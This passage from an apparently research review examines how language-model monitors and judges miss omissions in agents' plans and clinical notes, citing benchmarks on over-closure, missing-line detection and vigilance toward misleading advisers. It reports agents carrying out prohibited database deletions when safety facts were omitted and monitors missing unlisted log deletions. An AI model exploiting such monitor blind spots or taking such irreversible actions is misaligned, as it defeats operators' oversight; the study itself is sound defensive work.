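Asking for step-by-step reasoning on top of the rule raised the share of pairs that each model got entirely right, from 60.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 67.1% to 79.8% for Haiku and from 50.5% to 70.9% for Gemma. But it didn't solve implied coverage. Qwen and Haiku did slightly worse on those partial lists, and Gemma improved only from 0% to 6.7%.

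The prompt closest to an instruction to read literally adds a default, which is to be conservative and answer "unknown" whenever the model is uncertain that the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Compared with the stated rule alone, this halved Qwen's over-closure, from 26.9% to 13.0%, but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. Qwen also got slightly fewer pairs entirely right (56.6%, down from 60.0%), so the default mostly made it answer "unknown" more often without making it better at distinguishing complete evidence from incomplete evidence. Haiku hardly changed. Gemma improved, since its over-closure fell by 13.6 points and its under-closure rose by only 1.4.

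Whether Qwen's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the lists are complete. If half of them are, the default raises the share of wrong answers from about 20% to 22%. If only one in ten is, the default lowers that share from about 26% to 15%. Agents' plans are probably closer to the second case, because few of them list every operation. An operator who cares about false alarms would still need to know how the monitor handles an "unknown". If every "unknown" raises an alarm, the default could make the monitor unusable even though it is more accurate.

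A literal reader should also produce some of the added under-closure, because the phrase "master index" only suggests that a list is complete. CROWN-QA still counts "unknown" as an error in such cases. With the default, Qwen's accuracy on these complete lists fell from 89.7% to 72.1%.

Gemma's results show a limit of the instruction. Even with the default, Gemma answered "no" to all 312 partial lists that only implied they were incomplete. Its gains came from texts with clearer signals and from the decoys. An instruction about what to do when uncertain has no effect on a model that isn't uncertain, and Gemma seems to have treated the highlights digest as complete without any uncertainty.

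In the self-check, each model received its own first answer and a request to verify it. Qwen then answered "no" so much less often that its under-closure reached 42.3%. With implied coverage, it answered "no" to 53.8% of the complete lists and 42.3% of the partial ones, so it distinguished poorly between them. Haiku and Gemma instead over-closed more often after checking.

### Where completeness certificates go wrong

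A completeness certificate splits the judgement into three fields. The model describes what the question covers, then what the evidence covers and whether that coverage is complete, and then marks the evidence as sufficient ("true") or insufficient ("false"). A script turns "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". For a summary of the migration, a correct certificate would give the question's scope as all operations on the old server, describe the evidence as a partial list of main steps, and end with "false".

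Qwen and Haiku did better with certificates than with the stated rule, but Gemma did worse. Another script recorded the earliest field containing an error in each wrong certificate. That field was most often the description of the evidence, which accounted for 50.1% of Qwen's 858 wrong certificates, 45.4% of Haiku's 606 and 72.0% of Gemma's 1,438. In about a quarter of each model's wrong certificates, the first error was in the description of the question. Only 1.3% of Gemma's first went wrong at the final judgement, so Gemma very rarely described both scopes adequately and then drew the wrong conclusion.

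The fields show what a model reports, which may not be how it reached its answer. They could still help an operator, who can compare a line such as "complete list of all operations" with the plan in a few seconds. Asking for reasoning before the certificate made this check less dependable for two models on partial lists with a decoy. Accuracy fell by 29.8 points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku, perhaps because the reasoning gave them more room to connect the complete source with the partial list. Gemma's accuracy rose by 19.9 points on the same texts.

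### Real documents

Min and colleagues also used real conference proceedings and drug labels to build 533 sets, each with one question and three extracts. For the drug atropine, the question is whether the label's section on warnings and precautions contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". One extract is the whole section, another is one complete subsection, and the third is the label's "Highlights", which include a warning that they leave information out. In each proceedings set, the extracts are the full title lists of two collections, the full list of one of them, and a selection of titles from both.

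Given only the stated rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to every proceedings question, including those with complete lists. Gemma answered "no" to nearly all of them and was wrong on every incomplete extract. An operator who tested the wording on one model could therefore get the opposite behaviour from another.

Adding reasoning brought all three models to between 88% and 100% on both the complete lists and the lists that covered only one collection. The selections of titles remained difficult. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" to 27.8% of them, Gemma to 3.4% and Qwen to 66.5%. The models used the explicit warning in the drug labels much more easily, and under the same prompt Haiku scored 85.0%, Qwen 97.4% and Gemma 100%. There are no results on real documents for the default to "unknown" or the self-check.

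### One item as a question about a plan

The MLConf item needs few changes to become a question about the migration. The three titles become the steps of exporting the data, loading it and testing the new database, and the question becomes "Does the migration include deleting the old server's logs?" Only the sentence that introduces the steps varies.

| Sentence before the three steps | Type of coverage | Correct answer |
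| --- | --- | --- |
| "The master run list for the migration has these steps." | Complete, implied | No |
| "The briefing summary for the migration has these steps." | Partial, implied | Unknown |
| "This is the complete list of operations on the new server." | Scope mismatch | Unknown |
| "A complete run list exists. The migration has these steps." | Partial, with a decoy | Unknown |

If the results carried over, a monitor built on one of these models would often notice that a list for the new server omits the old server. It would usually treat the briefing summary as complete and conclude that the logs were safe.

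A monitor that reads the summary as complete would also conclude that there is no backup and raise an alarm, which would be false if the engineers routinely make one. Over-closure can therefore cause both missed deletions and false alarms. CROWN-QA can't show whether models assume a routine backup, because its only answers are "no" and "unknown", and a model that assumes the normal case would need to be able to answer "yes".

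### An inference, or just a "no"

Over-closure looks like an exhaustivity inference, but a model could make the same errors by favouring negative answers in general. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models two-way choices about legal texts, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", and then rephrased them as yes/no questions. Braun concludes that in English the models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreeing. The counts also fit a tendency to reject the statement in the question. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" meant accepting that the clause was valid, and all five models accepted statements less often with that wording than with the neutral one. Either tendency could lead a monitor to answer "no" to "Will the agent delete the logs?" whatever the plan contained.

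A fixed preference for negative answers explains only part of the CROWN-QA results. Such a preference would cause as many errors on scope mismatches as on partial lists, but Haiku's baseline answered "no" to both versions in 67.9% of the pairs with a partial list and only 13.3% of the pairs with a scope mismatch. Gemma also over-closed more often with certificates than with the stated rule, even though over-closing in a certificate means writing "true". Gemma's baseline is harder to defend as an exhaustivity inference, because a reader drawing that inference should drop it when the text states its coverage. Even with coverage stated outright, Gemma's baseline got both versions right in only 3.8% of complete–partial pairs.

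A model might also search the list for the phrase, fail to find it, and report the failed search as a "no". Varying what the list's author knows, as in the experiment with Laura's letters, could help distinguish this from an exhaustivity inference. A model that reasons about the author should answer "no" less often if the author has seen only part of the proceedings, even if the list has the same title. CROWN-QA doesn't vary the author's knowledge.

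### When the prompt names what is complete

Models make the opposite error when they are told whether a list is complete. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave six models short sets of facts and rules and told them which kinds of fact were complete. In one item, a service may be deployed if it has passed its tests and has approval, and the record mentions only the tests. The claim that the service may be deployed is false if the record is complete, and unknown if the record could be incomplete.

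When the prompt declared only some kinds of fact complete, four of the six models never wrongly answered "false" about the other kinds. But three of those four, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, failed to answer "false" in 38–50% of the cases where they should have. The fourth, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost perfect. In a version where the models had to approve, deny or ask for more information, the DeepSeek and Mistral models asked unnecessarily in 21–23% of the cases that called for a denial. A plan monitor that did this would send its operator questions it could have answered from the plan.

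Over-closure appeared again in one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, when the evidence was split between a complete source and an incomplete one. The model treated silence in the incomplete source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases. Belardinelli and colleagues generated their items from templates in a formal style, so the rates may not hold for ordinary prose. Still, the results from both benchmarks suggest that an operator who knows a plan is only a summary should tell the monitor so directly. A general instruction to be careful leaves the monitor to infer this without help.

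### Stronger models and actual tasks

CROWN-QA's models are well behind the best ones available. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74.8% of WorkBench's 690 simulated office tasks and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. Stronger models may also be better at recognizing a partial list, but Styles and Miller note that frontier models still occasionally mistake one for a complete list, though they do not give a rate. Many of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results, and their descriptions mention the limit. In one case, a model received five calendar events, assumed there were no others and answered from those.

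*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a safety-relevant fact is missing. One task is to delete a retired production database, which is prohibited if the latest backup failed or is too old. The benchmark removes such facts from the tools' output but keeps the rest of it true. With all the facts visible, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna carried out the prohibited operation in 3.0% of 300 tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5.3%. Each task was also run with several different omissions, and the agents carried out the operation at least once in 21.0% and 33.3% of tasks, respectively. These figures exaggerate the effect of missing facts because the agents had more chances to fail. GPT-6-Luna's average failure rate per omission was 7.9%.

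An agent that deletes the database without seeing the backup's status acts as if the backup were fine. That could be stereotype enrichment, or the agent may never have considered the backup. When Zhang and colleagues added a tool that supplied the missing facts on request, all ten models they tested carried out fewer prohibited operations, though some seldom used the tool before acting. A plan monitor could have a similar option to ask about the backup before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

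### A record and an intention

Almost everything in CROWN-QA is a record or a rule that already exists. If the master index is accurate and lacks a title, the conference didn't publish that paper. A plan describes what an agent intends to do, and even a complete plan doesn't prevent the agent from taking another step. A monitor can therefore be justified in answering "no" to "Does the migration include deleting the logs?" without knowing whether the agent will delete them. The monitor can safely read the plan as a complete list of what the agent will do only if software blocks every step that isn't in it.

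CROWN-QA is also easier than monitoring because its questions name the missing item. A plan monitor has to identify the logs as the missing item without this help, which requires an ability closer to the one *AbsenceBench* (2025) measures.

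## Judges that must find what a text leaves out

*AbsenceBench* gives a language model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asks which lines are missing. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could find every gap by comparing the two versions. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, scored 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing, so a model that listed every line in the document would score badly.

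The models found added text much more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting text, three of the models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. The choice of insertions may explain some of that difference, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in a code change more than most real additions would.

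The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on other parts of a text. Roughly, attention works by matching a query against a "key" for each piece of text, and a deleted line has no key to match. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on the code changes from 35.7% to 64.9%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. A plan monitor can't use this fix, because anyone who could place the markers would already know what the plan leaves out.

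The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks only the original 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so its scores may understate what current models can do.

The original models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for a monitor that has to find a single missing step. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because each wrong guess lowers the score more when there are few real gaps to find.

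### Clinical notes with one known gap

A plan monitor never sees a complete version of the plan. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a task that is closer to monitoring in this respect. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Three earlier audits found that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of scribes' errors. Companies often check the drafts with a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the draft and flags problems. The judge has no complete note to compare with the draft.

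Measuring how well judges find omissions requires notes with known gaps. Existing collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but when Fox and colleagues audited 98 of these notes against their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. They therefore built their own in several steps:

1. A model extracted a list of facts from each transcript without seeing any note.
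2. Three further model calls audited the list for unsupported facts, trivia and anything that could not have come from the transcript.
3. The researchers used the list to repair the reference note until it recorded the facts on the list. The result is the "clean" note.
4. They removed one fact from a copy, and a panel of models checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Each pair consists of a clean note and a faulty copy that leaves out one fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. For comparison, the researchers also made pairs in which the copy adds or alters a fact, which is called a commission. The main test set has 293 omission pairs and 202 commission pairs, but only 112 clean notes, because several faulty copies can share one clean original.

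Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat themselves. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the panel's check. The researchers deliberately kept some partial removals. A fragment of the fact survives in 86 of the omission pairs, and the note still states the whole fact elsewhere in 57.

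Each removed fact also has a grade of critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written criteria, two leading models barely agreed on these grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa rose to 0.662.

### Eight judges and two measures

The basic experiment tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. Half checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), and the other half also checked whether the note left out anything important (completeness). In each half, judges gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and they either answered once or had eight answers averaged.

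Fox and colleagues first measured paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the faulty note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting half:

Paired discrimination = P(faulty scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The simplest judge, which gave a single yes or no on faithfulness, scored exactly 0.50 on omissions, although it was given the transcript each time.

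In practice, a judge sees one note without a clean version to compare it with, so the researchers also measured detection and false alarm rates on single notes. They called a judge usable if it flagged at most 10% of clean notes and detected omissions at a clearly higher rate.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
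| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, scored, asked once | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The same, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Commercial judge, told that omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| The same, with that sentence deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| The same, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
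| Automatically optimised prompt | 23.0% | 21.9% |

Asking for completeness quadrupled the yes/no judge's detections, but it also made the judge flag nearly a third of the clean notes. A side experiment shows that the extra flags may have little to do with omissions. The researchers tested a judge with and without the completeness instruction on medical texts in which every error was a substitution and nothing was missing. The instruction raised detections from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. It made the judge more likely to flag any text, but no better at ranking faulty texts below sound ones.

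Replacing yes-or-no answers with a score made judges flag fewer notes but did not make them more accurate on individual notes. Averaging eight answers made little difference to either rate.

The commercial judge's prompt contained a sentence saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting it didn't help, but an explicit instruction to report omissions almost doubled detections compared with the version without the sentence, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Fox and colleagues still count this judge as unusable because its false-alarm rate exceeds their 10% limit, and its paired discrimination was only 0.556. But they chose that limit, and the instruction did more than lower the judge's threshold, since detections rose without more false alarms. This is the study's best evidence that one sentence can improve a plan monitor. It also suggests that removing an instruction to ignore gaps isn't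 enough to make a model look for them.

### Letting a program write the prompt

The researchers next used GEPA, a program that improves prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model read a record of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. The best prompt from the first search flagged 2 of 22 clean notes (9.1%) during development, but 21.9% of the clean notes in the main test set.

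A later prompt search held out 47 consultations for a final test. On that test, the best of the eight judges caught 11 of 131 omissions with the new prompt and 17 with the original, at a false alarm rate of 6.4% in both cases. Another prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the examples used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original on the final test. An operator who tunes a monitor on a few dozen plans could easily mistake such noise for improvement.

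The best prompt from the first search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The judge couldn't do this properly because it had no reasoning budget, meaning no room to write out intermediate steps, and could produce at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). When the researchers ran the same prompt with a high reasoning budget, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones.

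On the 47 consultations from the final test, reasoning also helped a judge with a plain prompt, which scored faithfulness and completeness. Its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.670, while the optimised prompt's rose from 0.546 to 0.669. A carefully handwritten prompt with eight worked examples hardly changed. The similar results for the plain and optimised prompts weaken the case that the optimised prompt worked because it listed the facts. The optimised prompt's practical advantage was that it gave nearly every clean note exactly 10 out of 10, so any lower score could serve as an alarm. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would have done the same if given the same budget.

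### List the facts, then check each one

The researchers' second method separates the two jobs. One call to a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another call audits the list and grades each fact by severity. The system then checks every fact against the note and records whether it is there in full, in part or not at all. If a critical fact is absent, the system raises an alarm. Each consultation has about 38 facts, so the system answers many small questions, each about whether the note contains a specific fact.

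The separate checks flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without one. The optimised prompt catches more omissions, and a single check with it costs about a tenth as much ($0.046 against $0.45 a note), but it flags a note only by giving it a score below 10. The separate checks identify the missing fact, so a doctor can look for the clindamycin allergy instead of rereading the whole note.

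A further experiment tested which part of the method matters. On the final-test notes, giving a judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list produced 0.786. By this measure, the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. The judge that gave an overall score reached only 0.699 with both the list and a high reasoning budget. A monitor given a list of things that could go wrong should therefore probably have to give a verdict on each one, rather than only say whether the plan looks safe.

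Detection also depends on how the system combines the answers. If it averages them, one missing fact out of 38 lowers the result by less than three points, a drop that is easy to miss because any note has small gaps. On the final-test notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

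### Critical facts only

The low false alarm rate depends on ignoring most omissions. When Fox and colleagues widened the rule to include supporting facts, which good notes often leave out, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%.

The wider rule's extra alarms carry little information. Among the notes that the narrow rule had passed, the wider rule flagged about 46% of the faulty ones and 34% of the clean ones. A cruder version of the method flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. It extracted about 62 facts per consultation, didn't audit them, and raised an alarm unless the note fully covered every one. Its average coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions, the highest in the main test, so its checks had picked up the missing facts, but its alarm rule didn't separate them from trivial ones.

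An instruction to flag every unlisted step would probably have the same effect on a plan monitor. The main difficulty is then deciding what counts as critical. A doctor who regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the narrow rule at first called only one critical. After seeing more of the context, the doctor called six critical and thought all ten mattered to some degree.

A judge that looks for omissions can also miss other faults. On commissions, the optimised prompt scored 0.978, but the coverage score from the separate checks had a paired discrimination of only 0.661, because inventing an examination doesn't remove anything from the note. A monitor that checks a plan against a list of expected steps would similarly need another check for steps that shouldn't be there.

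### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods failed when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. The rule about critical facts flagged none of these 57 notes. The optimised prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is about how often it flags clean notes.

Fox and colleagues defend counting such a note as faulty by pointing out that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they built. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the diagnosis still relies on. A reader who goes straight to the examination section would miss it, but someone who reads the whole note would often learn of it, so a judge's failure to flag the omission is less serious here than elsewhere.

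The same pattern could be more serious in a plan. Suppose the introduction to the migration plan mentions a backup that the engineers will have, but none of the steps makes one. The plan will pass a check for whether it mentions a backup, but checking which step makes the backup would expose the gap. Fox and colleagues propose a similar change for clinical notes, checking coverage section by section, but they haven't tested it.

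### From built notes to real ones

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Both methods raised seven or eight times as many false alarms as they had on the notes built for the study.

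The separate checks found that real notes left out an average of 2.0 facts each, compared with 1.1 for the built notes, in which the researchers had planted a single fault. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct, because the panel could have missed omissions in the notes it passed. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the optimised prompt had a detection rate of 32.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight basic judges, at its original threshold, had a detection rate of 29.9% and a false alarm rate of 9.8%. The researchers didn't reset the other method's threshold, so they haven't shown a setting that keeps its false alarm rate on real notes below 10%.

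When the monitor flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it still usually named the missing fact. An approximate comparison of the wording found that 34 of these 45 alarms named the fact that the panel had confirmed was missing. But the results mean that an operator can't tune a plan monitor on tidy, specially written plans and expect the same error rates on the plans that agents produce at work.

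### Does the test favour the method?

The method that lists facts and checks them resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both begin by having the same model extract facts from the transcript. The method could therefore do well because it and the test rely on the same model's selection of what belongs in a note.

Fox and colleagues offer several replies. The cruder system with 62 facts used different prompts and a different model for extraction, yet it scored 0.801 on paired discrimination for the final-test notes, within the range of the simpler version of their own method. Their extraction procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts from consultations for which people had already written fact lists. A doctor also read ten notes on which the method and the best basic judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the method every time.

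These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on one prompt or one model. They don't show whether clinicians in general would regard the missing facts as failures of documentation, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent labels for the omissions. The doctor in question was one of the authors and had helped to design the test. The researchers did all the work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and they recommend their own method. They have published the built notes, prompts and verdicts, so others can check most of the results, but not those on the commercial scribes' notes.

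They also chose both alarm rules after seeing some of the results. This seems to have done little harm in the case of the rule about critical facts, because that rule caught 27.8% of the omissions not used to choose it.

The choice of model is a larger uncertainty. Fox and colleagues repeated part of the study with a Gemini model whose reasoning they could not turn off. Commissions were still much easier to detect than omissions, at 0.95 to 0.96 against 0.55 to 0.68. But when asked a single question about faithfulness and completeness, the Gemini model detected about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%, which none of the eight designs had managed with the GPT model. A stronger model may therefore need less help from a list, although separate checks still detected more omissions than the single question on the final-test notes, 22.1% against 16.5%, when both had a false alarm rate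 of 2.1%.

### Not noticing and wrongly inferring

When a judge passes a note that leaves out the clindamycin allergy, it has probably missed the omission rather than concluded that the patient has no allergy, since the transcript mentions one. Min and colleagues measured a different kind of error. Their questions named the missing item, and the models drew the wrong conclusion from its absence.

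A plan monitor can miss a problem with the old server's logs because it fails to consider them, or because it infers from the plan's silence that nothing is wrong. An operator can't tell which mistake occurred from a low detection rate alone, and the two need different remedies. An instruction to read literally can correct the bad inference, but it won't prompt the monitor to consider the logs. A list of things to check will bring up the logs, though the monitor may still infer from the plan's silence that they are fine.

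Asking the monitor afterwards whether the agent will delete the logs only partly shows how it interpreted the plan. If it answers "unknown", it probably hadn't considered the logs. If it answers "no", it may have inferred that while reading or only when asked. A better test would give the monitor the same steps under two descriptions, one calling them the complete list of operations and the other calling them the main steps. A monitor that infers from the plan's omission of log deletion that the agent won't do it should rate the second version as riskier. One that never considers the logs should rate both versions the same, unless the words "main steps" prompt it to look for other steps.

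The checks on clinical notes avoid drawing conclusions from silence by testing only whether the note records a fact, which can be checked against the text. A separate rule determines what to do if it doesn't. A plan monitor could work the same way by first answering "Does any step specify what happens to the logs?" and assessing the danger later. If the plan doesn't mention the logs, a monitor that must immediately answer "Will the agent delete the logs?" has to draw a conclusion from silence, and its answer doesn't show that it did.

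### Where a plan monitor's list would come from

The method works on clinical notes because the transcript shows what they should contain. When the monitor reads the plan for the database migration, no transcript of the migration exists, so the monitor needs another source for its list of things to check.

The task itself is the most obvious source. A monitor told that the agent has to move a database can list what competent engineers do in such a case, including making a backup. It should do this without access to the plan, because the plan's three steps might influence what it lists. But the list covers only what ought to happen, so it would not include deleting the logs, which no one needs to do to move the data.

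The agent's permissions cover that case better. If the agent can delete files on the old server, the monitor can check what the plan says about each important group of files there, including the logs. But broad permissions would make the list of actions to check very long, and the agent wouldn't intend to take most of them. Nearly every sound plan would leave some out, just as nearly every clean note left out some of the 62 facts. The monitor could limit the list to actions that are hard to undo, which would serve the same purpose as the critical grade.

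Records of the agent's past actions could narrow the list further. If the agent deleted the logs after its last two migrations without mentioning it in either plan, log deletion belongs near the top. This method doesn't work for a new agent, which has no records, and it can miss actions that an agent takes for the first time.

Writing a good list is also harder for a model than using one. In one task in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged individual words or wrote out all the words that fitted the rule. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their F1 scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap between judging and listing fell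 from 0.259 to 0.008.

A migration has no rule as simple as the one about double letters. It is more like another of their tasks, in which models wrote tests for a program from a description of what it should do. Reasoning helped less there, reducing the gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus and bringing no improvement for GPT-5.1. The models also invented requirements that weren't in the description, so their tests rejected correct programs. The same error in a plan monitor would cause false alarms. For example, the monitor might insist on a second backup that nobody had asked for.

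Having another model review the checklist may not help much. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with faulty answer keys, reviewers detected wrongly included items at a rate 30 percentage points above their false alarm rate. For missing items the margin was 9 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Like the monitor, the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. People who know the system can add what the models overlook, and an operator can add an item whenever an incident reveals one.

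## Whether models trust an author less when the author has a motive

A monitor could read a plan cooperatively when its author has a good record and literally when the author could gain by leaving a step out, whereas a checklist treats every author alike. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment vigilance, and it covers both the author's competence and motives. Motives matter more when the missing step is deleting the logs, since an agent that plans to delete them can't have left the step out through ignorance.

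A test of vigilance needs honest authors as well as dishonest ones, because a monitor that has simply become more suspicious of everyone will also wrongly flag more of the honest ones.

### Advice and a spied answer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, ran three experiments on vigilance about motives. In the first, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of each. Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers as Player 1's. After making a first guess, Player 2 sees either advice that Player 1 chose to give or Player 1's actual answer, which Player 2 has spied on, and can then revise the guess. Depending on the payoffs, the players either share an interest in a correct answer or compete.

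Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and further when the players' interests were aligned. But asking the models to reason step by step made them more trusting in every condition. They then moved more than 60% of the way to Player 1's number in three of four cases, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for a spied answer.

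### How far to discount a recommendation

In the second experiment, all the information is deliberate advice, and the question is how much of it to believe. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational standard that Oktar and colleagues had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker values each action *a* that the listener might take as follows:

R(*a*) = λ × R_L(*a*) + (1 − λ) × R_S(*a*)

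R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). The speaker chooses message *u* with a probability proportional to

exp[β × Σ R(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*)],

where π(*a* | *u*) is the chance that a listener who takes the message at face value will do *a*, and β sets how strongly rewards drive the choice. A vigilant listener works backwards from the message to the likely quality of the product.

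In an invented example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad for the buyer (worth +1 or −1), the speaker earns a commission worth 2 for recommending it, and saying nothing is worth 0. With β at 1, an altruistic speaker recommends a good product 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time, so a recommendation raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 73%. A speaker with a benevolence of 0.2 recommends a good product 86% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, so a recommendation raises the probability only to 52%. Distrust in this model can return the listener to the prior belief but can't push the probability below it.

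The experiment covered decisions in finance, real estate and medicine. Each domain had 16 speakers, one for each combination of four degrees of closeness to the listener (such as stranger or friend) and four levels of reward for making the recommendation. The models rated the product after each recommendation. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each speaker and how attractive each reward was. The researchers fitted the rational model to those trust and reward ratings, then checked how well its predictions matched the product ratings.

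The match was close for the four large models without built-in reasoning, with correlations from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. It was weaker for three reasoning models, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it made the decision itself but −0.14 when it helped a user decide. The difference is worrying for a plan monitor, which also judges on someone else's behalf, although all of these models are now old.

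So the large models trusted some speakers less than others, in about the right pattern. The correlation doesn't show whether the amount of trust was right, because a model that believed every speaker too much could still rank them correctly. The format may also have helped, because rating all 16 speakers in one conversation made the differences between them obvious. A monitor may see only one plan at a time.

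### Real sponsorships

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit to the channel, giving each rating in a separate conversation. The close match with the rational model almost disappeared, with correlations ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 across twelve combinations of model and prompt.

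The researchers suspected that irrelevant detail was distracting the models, so they added a sentence to the prompt asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31, and eight of the twelve increases were statistically significant. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Prompts based on Grice's ideas or on bias helped less, which suggests that an operator who wants a wary monitor should mention the author's motives rather than the theory of implicature.

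This sentence seems to have made the models more selective in their distrust, since marking every product down by the same amount would not have changed the correlations. However, the researchers added it to the prompts for all three ratings, so it may have aligned the answers by making them all depend on the same consideration. They also had no independent measure of the products' quality, and every channel had a sponsor, so the results don't show how often a model with this prompt would distrust an honest recommendation.

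Even with the added sentence, the match was better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest in ten of twelve comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were practically zero. A monitor that accounts well for an author's motives in a three-step plan may not do so in a plan of several pages.

### Good advice lost along with bad

In the February 2026 version of *Under the Influence*, Robinson and colleagues had models play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, while another model either helped them or tried to make them fail. They scored each player's vigilance from −1 to 1, with higher scores for following good advice and ignoring bad advice. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% of the puzzles alone but had the lowest vigilance score of the five models, so being able to solve the puzzles didn't protect it from a misleading adviser. When the researchers warned players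 that the adviser might be malicious, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.03 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. Players got this warning only when the adviser was malicious, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would also make them less likely to follow good advice.

A later version of the paper fills that gap by testing six newer models on three tasks closer to an agent's work. The agent has to find a safe download link among websites that carry viruses, choose which of several code changes to merge, or pick the best of several online listings. Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time.

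The researchers also asked the models to estimate the value of the choices the advisers promoted. On average, the models valued the malicious adviser's choice at −0.47 and the helpful adviser's at +0.54. They could usually tell a bad choice from a good one when asked, yet they often followed the bad advice.

The researchers then built a "vigilance harness", a procedure around the model that uses these estimates and a setting, τ, which represents how well the agent does without help. The agent defers to advice more when τ is low. The table compares the harness with a prompt that warns the agent about malicious advice.

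| Condition | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
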